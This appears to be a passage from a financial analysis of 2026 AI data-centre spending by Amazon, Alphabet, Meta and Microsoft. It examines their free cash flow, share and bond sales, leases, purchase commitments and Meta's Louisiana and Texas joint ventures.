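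Interest on the debt is still small relative to Amazon's income. The company paid $736 million in interest in the second quarter, when operations brought in $45.4 billion. The interest figure excludes interest that Amazon adds to the cost of assets under construction, and payments will rise once they include a full year of interest on the new bonds.

Amazon had $80.9 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of June, some of it restricted, and it also held marketable securities. An outflow of $33.5 billion a quarter would use up that cash in a little over seven months. The fourth quarter should be easier, because holiday shoppers bring in cash and the 2026 plan leaves only about $48 billion of capex.

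Jassy's claim faces a harder test next year. If operating cash flow keeps growing at 29%, it will rise by about $49 billion over the twelve months to September 2027. Amazon could then increase its annual spending from $211 billion to about $260 billion without adding to its outflow of $42 billion a year. To end the outflow at that rate of growth, it would have to hold spending to about $217 billion, less than it plans to spend in 2026.

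## Alphabet: new shares sold to pay for data centres

Amazon covered its outflow mostly by borrowing, while Alphabet both borrowed and sold about $62 billion of new shares and preferred stock between June and September 2026. In July, Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public in 2004, according to FactSet data in Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026).

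| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| First quarter 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

The 2026 figures come from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), BTW Media and Rijo. Operating cash flow and free cash flow for the last quarter of 2025 are calculated from Alphabet's twelve-month totals. Some rows differ by $0.1 billion because of rounding. Free cash flow over the twelve months to September 2026 was still $19.7 billion, but only because that total includes the last quarter of 2025.

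The May forecast that Alphabet's free cash flow would stay positive for the full year will probably prove wrong. It stood at minus $4.8 billion after nine months, with at least $63 billion of capex still to come. To finish the year above zero, Alphabet would need about $68 billion of operating cash flow in the fourth quarter, 30% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Operating cash flow grew by only 13% over the first nine months. If it keeps growing at that rate, free cash flow for the year will be between minus $9 billion and minus $19 billion, depending on how much Alphabet spends.

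Higher spending plans account for much of the shortfall against forecasts. If operating cash flow grew 13%, it would be about $186 billion for the year. When analysts made their forecasts, Alphabet planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion, which would have left free cash flow close to zero. In July it added $15 billion to the plan.

### What drove the third-quarter outflow

Capex rose by $27.4 billion from a year earlier, accounting for about four-fifths of the $33.5 billion drop in Alphabet's free cash flow. On the results call, which Fitzgerald quotes, Alphabet said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. It generally assumes the servers and networking equipment will last six years, which some investors dispute. Depreciation was $8.4 billion in the quarter, about a sixth of capex, so most of the cost has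 not yet been deducted from Alphabet's profit.

The rest of the drop came from operating cash flow, which fell by $6.1 billion even though operating income rose 30%. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion, after releasing $3.8 billion a year earlier. According to Rijo, the largest items were a $7.8 billion increase in "other assets", $3.9 billion more in unpaid customer bills, $3.7 billion of income tax payments and $3.2 billion of added inventory.

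Without the $5.2 billion European Commission fine over its Android phone software, Alphabet's outflow would have been about $3.9 billion. Without the inventory build-up as well, it would have been about $0.6 billion, still far from the inflow of a year earlier.

The fine is a one-off, but others may follow. Alphabet took a $1.0 billion charge for two further European fines, which Google appealed in October (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

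### Chips built for sale

The inventory build-up seems less likely to be temporary. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Until recently, it installed them only in its own data centres, where customers could rent them. In April, Alphabet said it would start delivering TPUs to a small group of customers for use in their own data centres.

Google records the cost of a TPU system as capex if it builds the system for its own use, and as inventory if it builds it to sell. Building inventory lowers operating cash flow, so free cash flow falls either way. A sale should return the cash once the customer pays, while renting out a system recovers it over years.

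Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. The company put $11.0 billion of cash into inventory over those nine months, more than twice its total free cash outflow. In April it expected to record only a small part of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. If it delivers on that schedule, much of the cash will come back that year. But some will stay tied up for as long as hardware sales keep rising, because the business will need more stock each year.

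### The June share sale

On 1 June, seven weeks before it reported its first outflow, Alphabet (2026) announced that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares. Investors wanted more than it had offered, and the next day Alphabet (2026) priced a larger package worth $84.75 billion. The banks running the sale then used their options to buy extra securities, which brought the total to $90 billion, according to *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Alphabet in the sale.

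| $ billion | Announced 1 June | Priced 2 June | With banks' options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 15 | 18 | 20.7 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 15 | 16.75 | 19.3 |
| Private sale to Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shares to be sold gradually on the market | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **80** | **84.75** | **90** |

The public paid $355.20 for each voting Class A share and $351.80 for each non-voting Class C share. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company Warren Buffett built, paid about 1% less.

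Mandatory convertible preferred stock pays a fixed dividend for about three years and then turns into ordinary shares. Alphabet sold it in units of $50, each of which pays $3.125 a year, or 6.25%. In May 2029, a unit linked to Class A shares will convert according to the share price at the time:

- **Below about $355:** the holder gets 0.1408 of a share, worth less than $50.
- **Between about $355 and $444:** the holder gets however much of a share is worth $50.
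- **Above about $444:** the holder gets 0.1126 of a share, worth more than $50.

Buyers therefore bear the loss if the shares fall, and they give up the first 25% of any rise. In return they receive a dividend, which costs Alphabet about $1.2 billion a year. Unlike interest on a bond, the dividend does not reduce free cash flow.

The $40 billion of gradual sales, known as an at-the-market programme, is instead meant to recover the cash Alphabet spends on employees' taxes. Employees owe income tax on the shares they receive as part of their pay. Alphabet will continue to keep back some of those shares and pay the tax in cash, which it expected to come to about $30 billion in 2026.

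### Why Alphabet sold shares, and what it cost shareholders

Alphabet had plenty of money, with $126.8 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March against $81 billion of debt. In Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said demand for the company's AI services meaningfully exceeded supply. Finance chief Anat Ashkenazi described the sale as a proactive step that would let Alphabet invest while keeping one of the strongest balance sheets in the world.

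Alphabet's commitments to suppliers grew by nearly $500 billion between the end of March and the end of June. The company did not link this increase to the share sale, but commitments of that size are a good reason to raise money before the payments fall due.

The new shares reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company. Alphabet has about 12.3 billion shares, based on its second-quarter earnings per share. By the final numbers in Davis Polk's *Alphabet $90 Billion Equity and Equity-Linked Offerings*, the offerings included 59 million ordinary shares and preferred stock that will convert into 44 million to 54 million more. Berkshire's purchase adds about 29 million, bringing the total to roughly 1.1% of the company. Selling the other $40 billion at June's prices would add 0.9%.

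Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* put the effective dilution at less than 1%. That figure excludes the $30 billion for staff taxes, which the article called an administrative change. It also accounts for capped calls, options that Alphabet bought to offset some of the dilution if its share price rises.

Leaving out the $30 billion understates how much the sale dilutes existing shareholders. Alphabet used to pay these taxes from its own cash, without issuing shares to replace that cash. It now issues shares to cover them, which leaves $30 billion more for other spending, including data centres.

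Morningstar valued Alphabet's shares at $433 each. On that estimate, Alphabet sold its ordinary shares, including those sold to Berkshire, for about $7 billion less than they were worth. But by the close on 29 October, Class A shares had fallen to $283.82, and Alphabet had sold at prices about 25% above that. In its gradual sales, Alphabet must now issue about a quarter more shares than in June to raise the same amount.

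### Bonds and buybacks

Alphabet's debt has also grown, from $16 billion to $100 billion, according to Saran (2026) in *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments*. The company raised more than $85 billion of debt in six currencies in the year to June 2026. It then issued $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, which would take the total to about $130 billion before any repayments.

Alphabet raised about $62 billion from shares and $49 billion from notes over the second and third quarters, while its free cash outflow was $15 billion. Staff taxes and dividends accounted for some of the difference, but the company was also preparing for higher spending.

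Alphabet has told investors that capex will "increase significantly" in 2027, without giving a number. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives an expected figure of $300 billion. If operating cash flow grew by 13% next year, spending that much would leave an outflow of about $90 billion. If it grew by 30%, as operating income is now, the outflow would be nearer $60 billion. The $111 billion Alphabet raised in six months would cover either outflow for one year, but not two years of the larger one.

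Alphabet has also halted the buybacks it began in 2015. It was still buying shares in the third quarter of 2025, but bought none in the third quarter of 2026, when it sold $12.4 billion of new shares. It has kept its dividend, which it raised by 5% in April.

### More than a trillion dollars of commitments

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, which are contracts for chips, servers, electricity, video rights and other supplies it had not yet received. It had another $152 billion of obligations, including $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not started.

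Most of this money will eventually reduce free cash flow. Payments for servers will count as capex, while electricity, video rights and parts for TPU systems will lower operating cash flow. The effect of leases is less predictable. Alphabet does not subtract finance-lease principal when it calculates free cash flow, so some of the $130.5 billion may never appear in that figure.

The purchase commitments overlap with Alphabet's capex plans, so adding the two together would count some spending twice. A server that Alphabet has ordered under one of these contracts becomes capex when the company pays for it. 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026), however, describes the commitments as separate from the capex budget.

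According to the same article, about $201 billion of the $811 billion that Alphabet had committed by the end of June was due within a year. That is more than the $180 billion its operations generated over the twelve months to September, although some of the $201 billion is for running costs that are already deducted from operating cash flow. The other $610 billion is due later, some of it after 2031. If Alphabet paid all of it evenly between mid-2027 and the end of 2031, it would pay about $136 billion a year.

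These contracts limit how far Alphabet can cut spending if demand weakens, because it would still owe money on them even if it stopped signing new ones. Alphabet's customers have also made commitments, and Google Cloud's contracted backlog was $568 billion at the end of September. But that was only $106 billion more than in March, while Alphabet's own purchase commitments had grown by roughly $600 billion.

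The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet also needs computing power for Search, YouTube and its Gemini AI models, which have no such backlog. But it does mean that the company is relying on future sales, as well as signed contracts, to pay its suppliers. The backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. It will pay only if those companies' tenants or customers fail to, so the guarantees may cost it nothing. But tenants are most likely to default if demand for AI computing falls, which would also reduce Alphabet's own cash flow.

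### The share price fall on 29 October

Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.64% the day after its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates of the market value lost during the day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion. Commentators attributed the fall to a paper loss on investments, slower growth in Search, and the cash outflow.

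The paper loss is the least convincing explanation. Alphabet wrote down its equity investments by $8.7 billion, which cut its earnings by 55 cents to $2.12 a share. Analysts had expected $3.02, and 정 (2026) points out in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* that Alphabet would have earned only $2.67 even without the loss. Investors had also looked past such an item in July, when Alphabet reported a $99 billion paper gain and its shares fell nearly 7%, according to Fortune (2026).

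Investors' reaction in July is also the best evidence that they care about cash flow. Second-quarter revenue was 2.2% above expectations (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*), and Cloud revenue grew 82%. The bad news was that free cash flow was negative for the first time and Alphabet raised its planned spending. In October, independent analyst Luke Lango told clients that Alphabet was paying for its expansion "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

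But the October outflow was only $3.2 billion larger than July's, and Alphabet did not change its spending plan for 2026. Amazon's outflow was nearly four times as large, yet its shares fell only 5% to 7% after hours. Something else probably made Alphabet's shares fall so steeply, and Search is the most likely cause.

Search revenue grew 12% to $63.4 billion, after growing 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first. Analysts had expected 15% growth. The shortfall was less than $2 billion, but David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said investors feared that AI was starting to hurt Google's main business.

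Google's own figures partly support that fear. Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but clicks on ads across Search and Google's other properties grew by only 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months. The average price per click rose 4% in both periods, so the slowdown came from weaker growth in clicks.

Chief business officer Philipp Schindler partly blamed the slowdown on AI Mode, Google's conversational version of Search, which earns less per query than traditional Search. He also cited currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Google did not say how much AI Mode had cost it. Schindler said most AI Mode searches were additional and would create more opportunities to sell ads over time. If he is right, the slowdown could be temporary.

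Advertising pays for much of Alphabet's data-centre building. Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion of operating income in the third quarter, $12.2 billion less than Alphabet spent on capex. The more that slower Search growth holds back this income, the more Alphabet will have to raise from lenders and shareholders.

### Growth in Google Cloud

Google Cloud did much better than Search. Its revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, after growth of 63% in the first quarter and 82% in the second. Analysts had expected $29.6 billion. Operating income tripled to $11.1 billion. Cloud's profit margin widened to 36.2%, from 32.9% in the first quarter, although some investors had worried that it had peaked.

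Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives argued that this mattered more than the weaker Search figure. The result shows that customers want what Alphabet is building, and that the company has so far been able to sell it at a good profit. Pichai said in April that Cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand.

But the growth rate may overstate how fast the rental business is expanding. Sales of TPU systems were a "meaningful contributor" to third-quarter growth, and Alphabet records that revenue when it ships the hardware. In April, Ashkenazi warned that this revenue would fluctuate from quarter to quarter. Alphabet earns rental revenue for as long as a customer uses its computing power, but it needs a new order to record more hardware revenue.

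## Meta: the same spending without a cloud business to rent it out

Of the three companies that burned cash in the third quarter of 2026, Meta had the smallest outflow, at $2.1 billion. But unlike Amazon and Alphabet, Meta has no cloud business through which to rent out the computing capacity it builds, so it must recover its spending through advertising and its own AI products.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
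|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| First quarter 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

The 2025 figures come from Meta (2025), those for the first quarter of 2026 from Meta (2026), and the latest from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Capex includes principal repayments on finance leases.

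Meta's capex rose by more than half between the first and second quarters. In April, the company raised its 2026 spending plan by $10 billion, citing higher component prices as the main reason.

Meta's operating cash flow hardly moved during 2026, and in the third quarter it was only 9% higher than a year earlier, although revenue grew 26%. Costs grew faster than revenue. In January, Meta (2026) told investors that infrastructure costs, including depreciation and payments to other companies for cloud computing, would account for most of the year's growth in expenses. Unlike depreciation, the cloud payments use cash, so Meta's AI spending reduces free cash flow by lowering operating cash flow as well as through capex.

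Meta had free cash flow of about $11 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Its guidance leaves $49 billion to $59 billion of capex for the fourth quarter. To keep free cash flow positive for the full year, it would need at least $38 billion of fourth-quarter operating cash flow, 16% more than in the third. Meta expects holiday advertising to lift revenue by 13% to 18%, so this is possible, but only if capex comes in near the bottom of the range.

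### The $9.9 billion legal charge

Meta's third-quarter operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion, mainly because of a $9.9 billion charge related to a legal settlement. The company agreed in August to settle a case that US state attorneys general brought over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating income would have risen 11% to $22.9 billion.

The charge had much less effect on cash. Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, depending partly on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Accounting rules require a company to record a probable loss when it can estimate the amount, even if it will pay years later.

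The cash flow figures also suggest that Meta paid little of the settlement in the third quarter. If it had paid the full $9.9 billion, operating cash flow without the payment would have been about $42.7 billion, 42% higher than a year earlier. Such a jump is unlikely because operating income before the charge grew by only 11%. If Meta spreads the $18 billion evenly, it will pay about $1.8 billion a year, so even a full year's payment in the third quarter would not account for the whole outflow.

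Free cash flow fell by $12.7 billion from a year earlier because capex rose by $15.5 billion while operating cash flow rose by only $2.8 billion.

A second legal case could cost more. On the day Meta published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Meta plans to appeal. If it loses, the payment would use about 30% of its cash and securities.

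### Advertising and Muse

Advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter, 98% of Meta's revenue. The company showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more per ad on average, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

On its July results call, Meta (2026) presented its advertising growth as evidence that its AI investments are paying off. It said 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making ads. But advertising would probably have grown somewhat without the new data centres, and the revenue figures don't show how much of the growth is due to them.

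Meta's other intended source of income is AI products that people use directly. It launched a subscription called Meta One in the summer and a personal AI agent, Muse, in September. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*.

Muse is currently expensive to run. On the October call, which Fitzgerald quotes, Meta said it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". Profitability therefore depends on revenue growing as well as costs falling, and Meta has more control over the costs.

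When an analyst pressed chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in spring about the returns on this spending, he acknowledged that Meta did not have "a very precise plan" for how each product would grow from month to month, the Financial Times reported. Since then, Meta has launched Muse and set a target for its costs, but it has raised the bottom of its spending range and put off its capex forecast for 2027.

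Meta's results show no sign that it has begun selling computing capacity on a large scale. All its revenue outside advertising, including sales of virtual reality headsets, came to $1.5 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Even if some of that came from renting out computing power, it would be far less than Google Cloud's $30.7 billion.

The lack of a cloud business matters most if Meta builds too much. Customers have signed contracts to buy more than $560 billion of future cloud services from each of Amazon and Google, while Meta relies on advertisers, most of whom can cut their spending at short notice. Meta has committed to spend about $825 billion, mainly on data centres, AI infrastructure and cloud computing, according to Reuters' *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). That is more than six years of operating cash flow at the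 third-quarter rate, although some of the commitments are for running costs, as at Alphabet.

Meta is less exposed than Amazon to the failure of any single customer because its revenue comes from millions of advertisers. Amazon's cloud contracts include very large commitments from AI developers such as Anthropic, whose ability to pay depends on their own growth.

### How the Louisiana and Texas ventures work

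Meta has moved two large data centre projects into special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that own the buildings and rent them to Meta. Meta (2025) set out the terms for Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana:

1. Meta began construction, then transferred land and unfinished buildings to a new joint venture.
2. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%. The funds paid in about $7 billion of cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta.
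3. The owners share the development costs, about $27 billion in total, in proportion to their stakes. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling debt to the bond manager PIMCO and other investors.
4. Once the buildings are ready, Meta will rent the whole campus. The first leases last four years, and Meta can extend them.
5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the campus's value.

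The project in El Paso, Texas, has a similar structure. Funds managed by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, own 80% of the $14 billion venture (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture*).

| | Louisiana | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the other 80% | Blue Owl funds | BlackRock funds |
| Expected cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Meta's 20% share | $5.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
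| Outside investors' share | $21.6 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Rent begins | 2029 | 2028 |

Lenders seem to be providing nearly all the outside money for Meta's Texas data centre. BlackRock led a $12 billion debt sale for the project, according to *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is slightly more than the outside investors' share of the cost. The extra could cover interest until Meta starts paying rent.

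Meta's free cash flow shows little of this spending during construction. If Meta built both campuses itself, it would record the whole $41 billion as capex. Under these arrangements it pays about $8 billion, and the other $33 billion never appears in its cash flow statement as construction spending. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even the $8 billion will count as capex or appear elsewhere in the accounts as an investment.

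Spread evenly over four years, $33 billion is about $2 billion a quarter, so Meta's third-quarter outflow could have been roughly twice as large if it had paid for both campuses itself. This is a rough estimate, because construction spending is uneven and the Texas venture was only a few months old.

The cost will reduce free cash flow later, as rent. The Louisiana contracts are operating leases, so the rent counts as a running cost and lowers operating cash flow. Over time, Meta will probably pay more than if it had built the campuses with its own money, because the rent has to cover the lenders' interest and the owners' profit.

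The ventures also leave out a large part of a data centre's cost. The $27 billion for Louisiana covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not servers. If Meta buys the servers itself, they will count as capex.

### What Meta guarantees

A four-year lease would normally be a poor basis for financing a $27 billion campus, because the tenant could leave long before investors recovered their money. The guarantee on the Louisiana campus reduces that risk.

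Suppose, with invented figures, that Meta guaranteed a value of $20 billion for the campus and then decided not to renew a lease. If the campus was worth $14 billion by then, Meta would owe the venture $6 billion, unless the contract capped the payment at a lower amount. If it was worth $20 billion or more, Meta would owe nothing.

Meta says the short leases give it flexibility. It can leave without paying rent for the full life of the buildings, and the cap on its guarantee limits its loss. But Meta is most likely to want to leave if demand for AI computing has collapsed, when the campus would also be worth least and the guarantee would cost the most. The Financial Times notes that such vehicles can obscure who will bear the losses if demand falls short. In Louisiana, Meta would bear losses up to the cap, and the venture's investors would bear the rest.

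### The October share sale

Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading when it published its third-quarter results, but closed 7% lower the next day. Phillips took the fall as a sign that investors were growing concerned about data centre spending. On 26 October, four days later, Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, its first such sale since 2013, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026).

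Morningstar's *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026) gives the original breakdown:

- **$22.5 billion of ordinary Class A shares**, through forward sales
- **$12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock**, the type of security that Alphabet also sold in June
- **Up to $60 billion of shares sold gradually on the market**, possibly from the first quarter of 2027

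Investor demand for the Class A shares was high enough that Meta increased that part of the plan to $25 billion, bringing the whole plan to $97.5 billion. It sold 40 million shares at $625 each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026), 11% above the after-hours price of $560.85 that Fortune (2026) reported following the July results.

In a forward sale, the public buys shares immediately but the company receives its money later. Subsidiaries of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs agreed to provide the 40 million shares, which they could borrow from existing shareholders, and underwriters sold them to the public. Meta must settle by 19 November 2027 and expects to receive about $24.9 billion in exchange for new shares. The banks can then use the new shares to return the ones they borrowed.

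Until then, Meta receives no cash from the sale and does not need to issue the shares, but it has largely fixed the price. It will still receive about $622 a share if the market price falls to $500 before settlement, though it will miss out on the gain if the price rises to $800. The arrangement suits a company that expects to need the money more in 2027 than in 2026.

The preferred stock brings in cash as soon as the sale closes. Meta offered it as 250 million units at $50 each, and planned to let the underwriters buy up to 37.5 million more, which would add almost $1.9 billion. Meta said it would use the proceeds for general corporate purposes.

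The full plan would dilute existing shareholders by about 6%. Meta had 2.54 billion shares in April, according to its *Form 10-Q For the Quarterly Period Ended March 31, 2026* (2026). The forward sale adds 1.6% to that number. At $625 a share, the preferred stock would add about 0.8% when it converts, and the $60 billion programme would add 3.8%.

### Shares without votes

The $60 billion would come from a new class of non-voting shares, Class C. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the company will create the class on 19 January 2027 and give shareholders one Class C share for every share they already own. This works much like a two-for-one stock split, so investors will hold twice as many shares, each worth roughly half as much.

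Through holding companies, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, own about 12% of Meta's shares but control 56.1% of the votes. Those votes alone were enough to approve the change, which a committee of independent directors had also recommended.

Selling $60 billion of ordinary Class A shares at $625 would have reduced the couple's voting power only to about 55%, so Zuckerberg didn't need this programme to be non-voting to keep control. But Meta also plans to pay employees with Class C shares, and regularly issuing voting shares could eventually end the couple's majority. Because Class C shares are non-voting, Meta can keep raising money from shareholders without that happening.

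### Bonds, buybacks and staff cuts

Meta borrowed before it sold shares, issuing $55 billion of debt in the six months to early May 2026, according to the Financial Times. At the end of September it had $82.5 billion of cash and marketable securities, slightly more than its $80.9 billion of long-term debt. The long-term debt figure excludes most of the money investors have lent to build the Louisiana and Texas campuses.

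Meta also stopped buying back shares. It spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, but nothing in the fourth quarter or in the first quarter of 2026. By May, the pause was the longest since the programme began in 2017. In October, Meta arranged to sell $37.5 billion of ordinary and preferred stock in a few days, more than it had spent on buybacks in all of 2025.

The staff cuts save much less. Meta announced about 8,000 layoffs in May, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and recorded $1.2 billion of severance costs in the second quarter. If each job cost $500,000 a year in pay and other expenses, the cuts would save $4 billion a year, or about ten days of Meta's planned 2026 capex. Meta also intends to move money from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, to AI.

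Meta's cash and securities, plus the money from its October sales, should cover another year of heavy spending. If capex stays at the rate Meta's guidance implies for the fourth quarter, it will be $197 billion to $237 billion in 2027. If operating cash flow grows 9% from its third-quarter rate, it will reach about $143 billion, leaving an outflow of $54 billion to $94 billion. Meta's cash and securities at the end of September, plus the money from the preferred stock and the forward sale, come to about $120 billion. An outflow at the top of the range would leave little of that for 2028 unless Meta also sold its non-voting shares or borrowed more.

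## Microsoft: still positive, partly because it leases

Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with positive free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, at $18.6 billion. The largest reason was its operating cash flow of $58.0 billion, about $16 billion more than Amazon's or Alphabet's and $25 billion more than Meta's. Leasing also helped, because the $7.4 billion of finance leases Microsoft began during the quarter added capacity but took little cash at the start. If it had paid for that capacity upfront, its free cash flow would have been $11.2 billion. Late deliveries from outside suppliers may have added as much as $6.6 billion to free cash flow, though probably much less.

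Microsoft's free cash flow was $27.7 billion higher than Alphabet's. Of that, $15.7 billion came from higher operating cash flow and $12.0 billion from lower spending on equipment. Its lead over Amazon was $52.1 billion, 70% of which came from lower spending on equipment. Its lead over Meta came entirely from higher operating cash flow, since Meta spent less cash on equipment than Microsoft did.

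### Operating cash flow and Azure

Microsoft's operating cash flow grew 29% from a year earlier, which the company attributed to strong cloud billings and collections. Its margins are also unusually high. It earned $45.9 billion in operating income on $92.3 billion of revenue, according to its *FY27 Q1* results release.

Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the third quarter. This was the first time the company had reported quarterly revenue for Azure, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Growth had been 40% in the first quarter and 43% in the second, and Microsoft expects 49% to 50% in the fourth.

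Some of Microsoft's latest growth was especially good for free cash flow because it needed little extra capex. Engineers got more work out of the company's existing AI chips, and Microsoft sold the spare capacity through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. They also found underused general-purpose processors that the company could rent out. But finance chief Amy Hood told investors that such gains are hard to predict, and Microsoft is counting on more of them in the fourth quarter.

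### Free cash flow with and without leases

The table shows what Microsoft's free cash flow would have been if it had bought everything it took on under new finance leases.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Cash paid for property and equipment | Reported free cash flow | New finance leases | Free cash flow after subtracting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 45.1 | 19.4 | 25.7 | 11.1 | 14.6 |
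| First quarter 2026 | 46.7 | 30.9 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 11.1 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 55.4 | 35.8 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 11.2 |

The 2026 figures come from the company's results calls in April, July and October. The 2025 cash payment is operating cash flow minus free cash flow, both taken from VectorShift's summary.

Microsoft took on $17.7 billion of new finance leases in the first nine months of 2026, equal to a third of the $54.0 billion of free cash flow it reported. Free cash flow would still have been positive in each quarter if Microsoft had bought those assets with cash instead. For the last quarter of 2025, Murugaboopathy and Dogra put operating cash flow at $35.8 billion, slightly less than the $37.5 billion of capex including finance leases.

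Subtracting a lease's full value when it begins is a strict measure, because Microsoft will pay for the lease over many years. Meta's definition of free cash flow is less strict and subtracts only the lease principal repaid each quarter. In June 2025, Microsoft expected to pay about $5.2 billion, including interest, on its existing finance leases in the fiscal year to June 2027. That suggests Meta's method would reduce Microsoft's quarterly free cash flow by roughly $1 billion, plus any principal repaid on newer leases.

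Finance leases raise Microsoft's free cash flow, but they don't hide its fall over the past year. Reported free cash flow fell by $7.1 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. With new finance leases subtracted, it fell by only $3.4 billion, because Microsoft began fewer of them in 2026.

July's change in the assumed life of data centres, from 15 to 25 years, probably contributed to that drop. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the change makes such a lease more likely to count as an operating lease.

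The change lowered planned capex, but it will tend to lower free cash flow in later years, because all the rent on an operating lease reduces operating cash flow, not just the interest. Microsoft will owe its landlords the same amount either way. Rising payments on operating leases were already holding back its operating cash flow in the first half of 2026.

Microsoft has partly replaced bonds with leases as a source of finance. In the nine months to March 2026, when its rivals were borrowing heavily, it reduced its debt from $43.2 billion to $40.3 billion. Over the same period its finance lease liabilities grew from $46.2 billion to $62.9 billion, according to data from OpenCapital. Microsoft was therefore not paying for the build-out entirely from its own income, although it would appear so from its bonds alone.

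### Capacity rented from smaller cloud companies

Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion in the third quarter, including finance leases. It had planned more than $50 billion. Hood said the company had received some outside capacity later than expected. Microsoft rents computing power from "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in AI computing, including CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Lambda and Nscale.

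The delay probably lowered capex more than it raised free cash flow, because capex counts finance leases in full from the start. If the missing $5 billion was all leased chips, their arrival would have raised capex by that amount but hardly changed the quarter's cash payments. Hood mentioned late deliveries of leased chips but didn't say how much of the shortfall they explained.

There is some evidence for a larger effect. Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment were 14.3% below analysts' forecasts, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Even if delays caused that entire $6.6 billion difference, Microsoft would still have had about $12 billion of free cash flow without them.

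Some capacity that Microsoft expected in the fourth quarter has also been delayed until the first half of 2027, and Microsoft may be partly responsible. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft asked for better networking equipment in the capacity it is renting from IREN, delaying the start of some of it until January or February. IREN confirmed that a customer's design revision had affected its schedule but did not name the customer.

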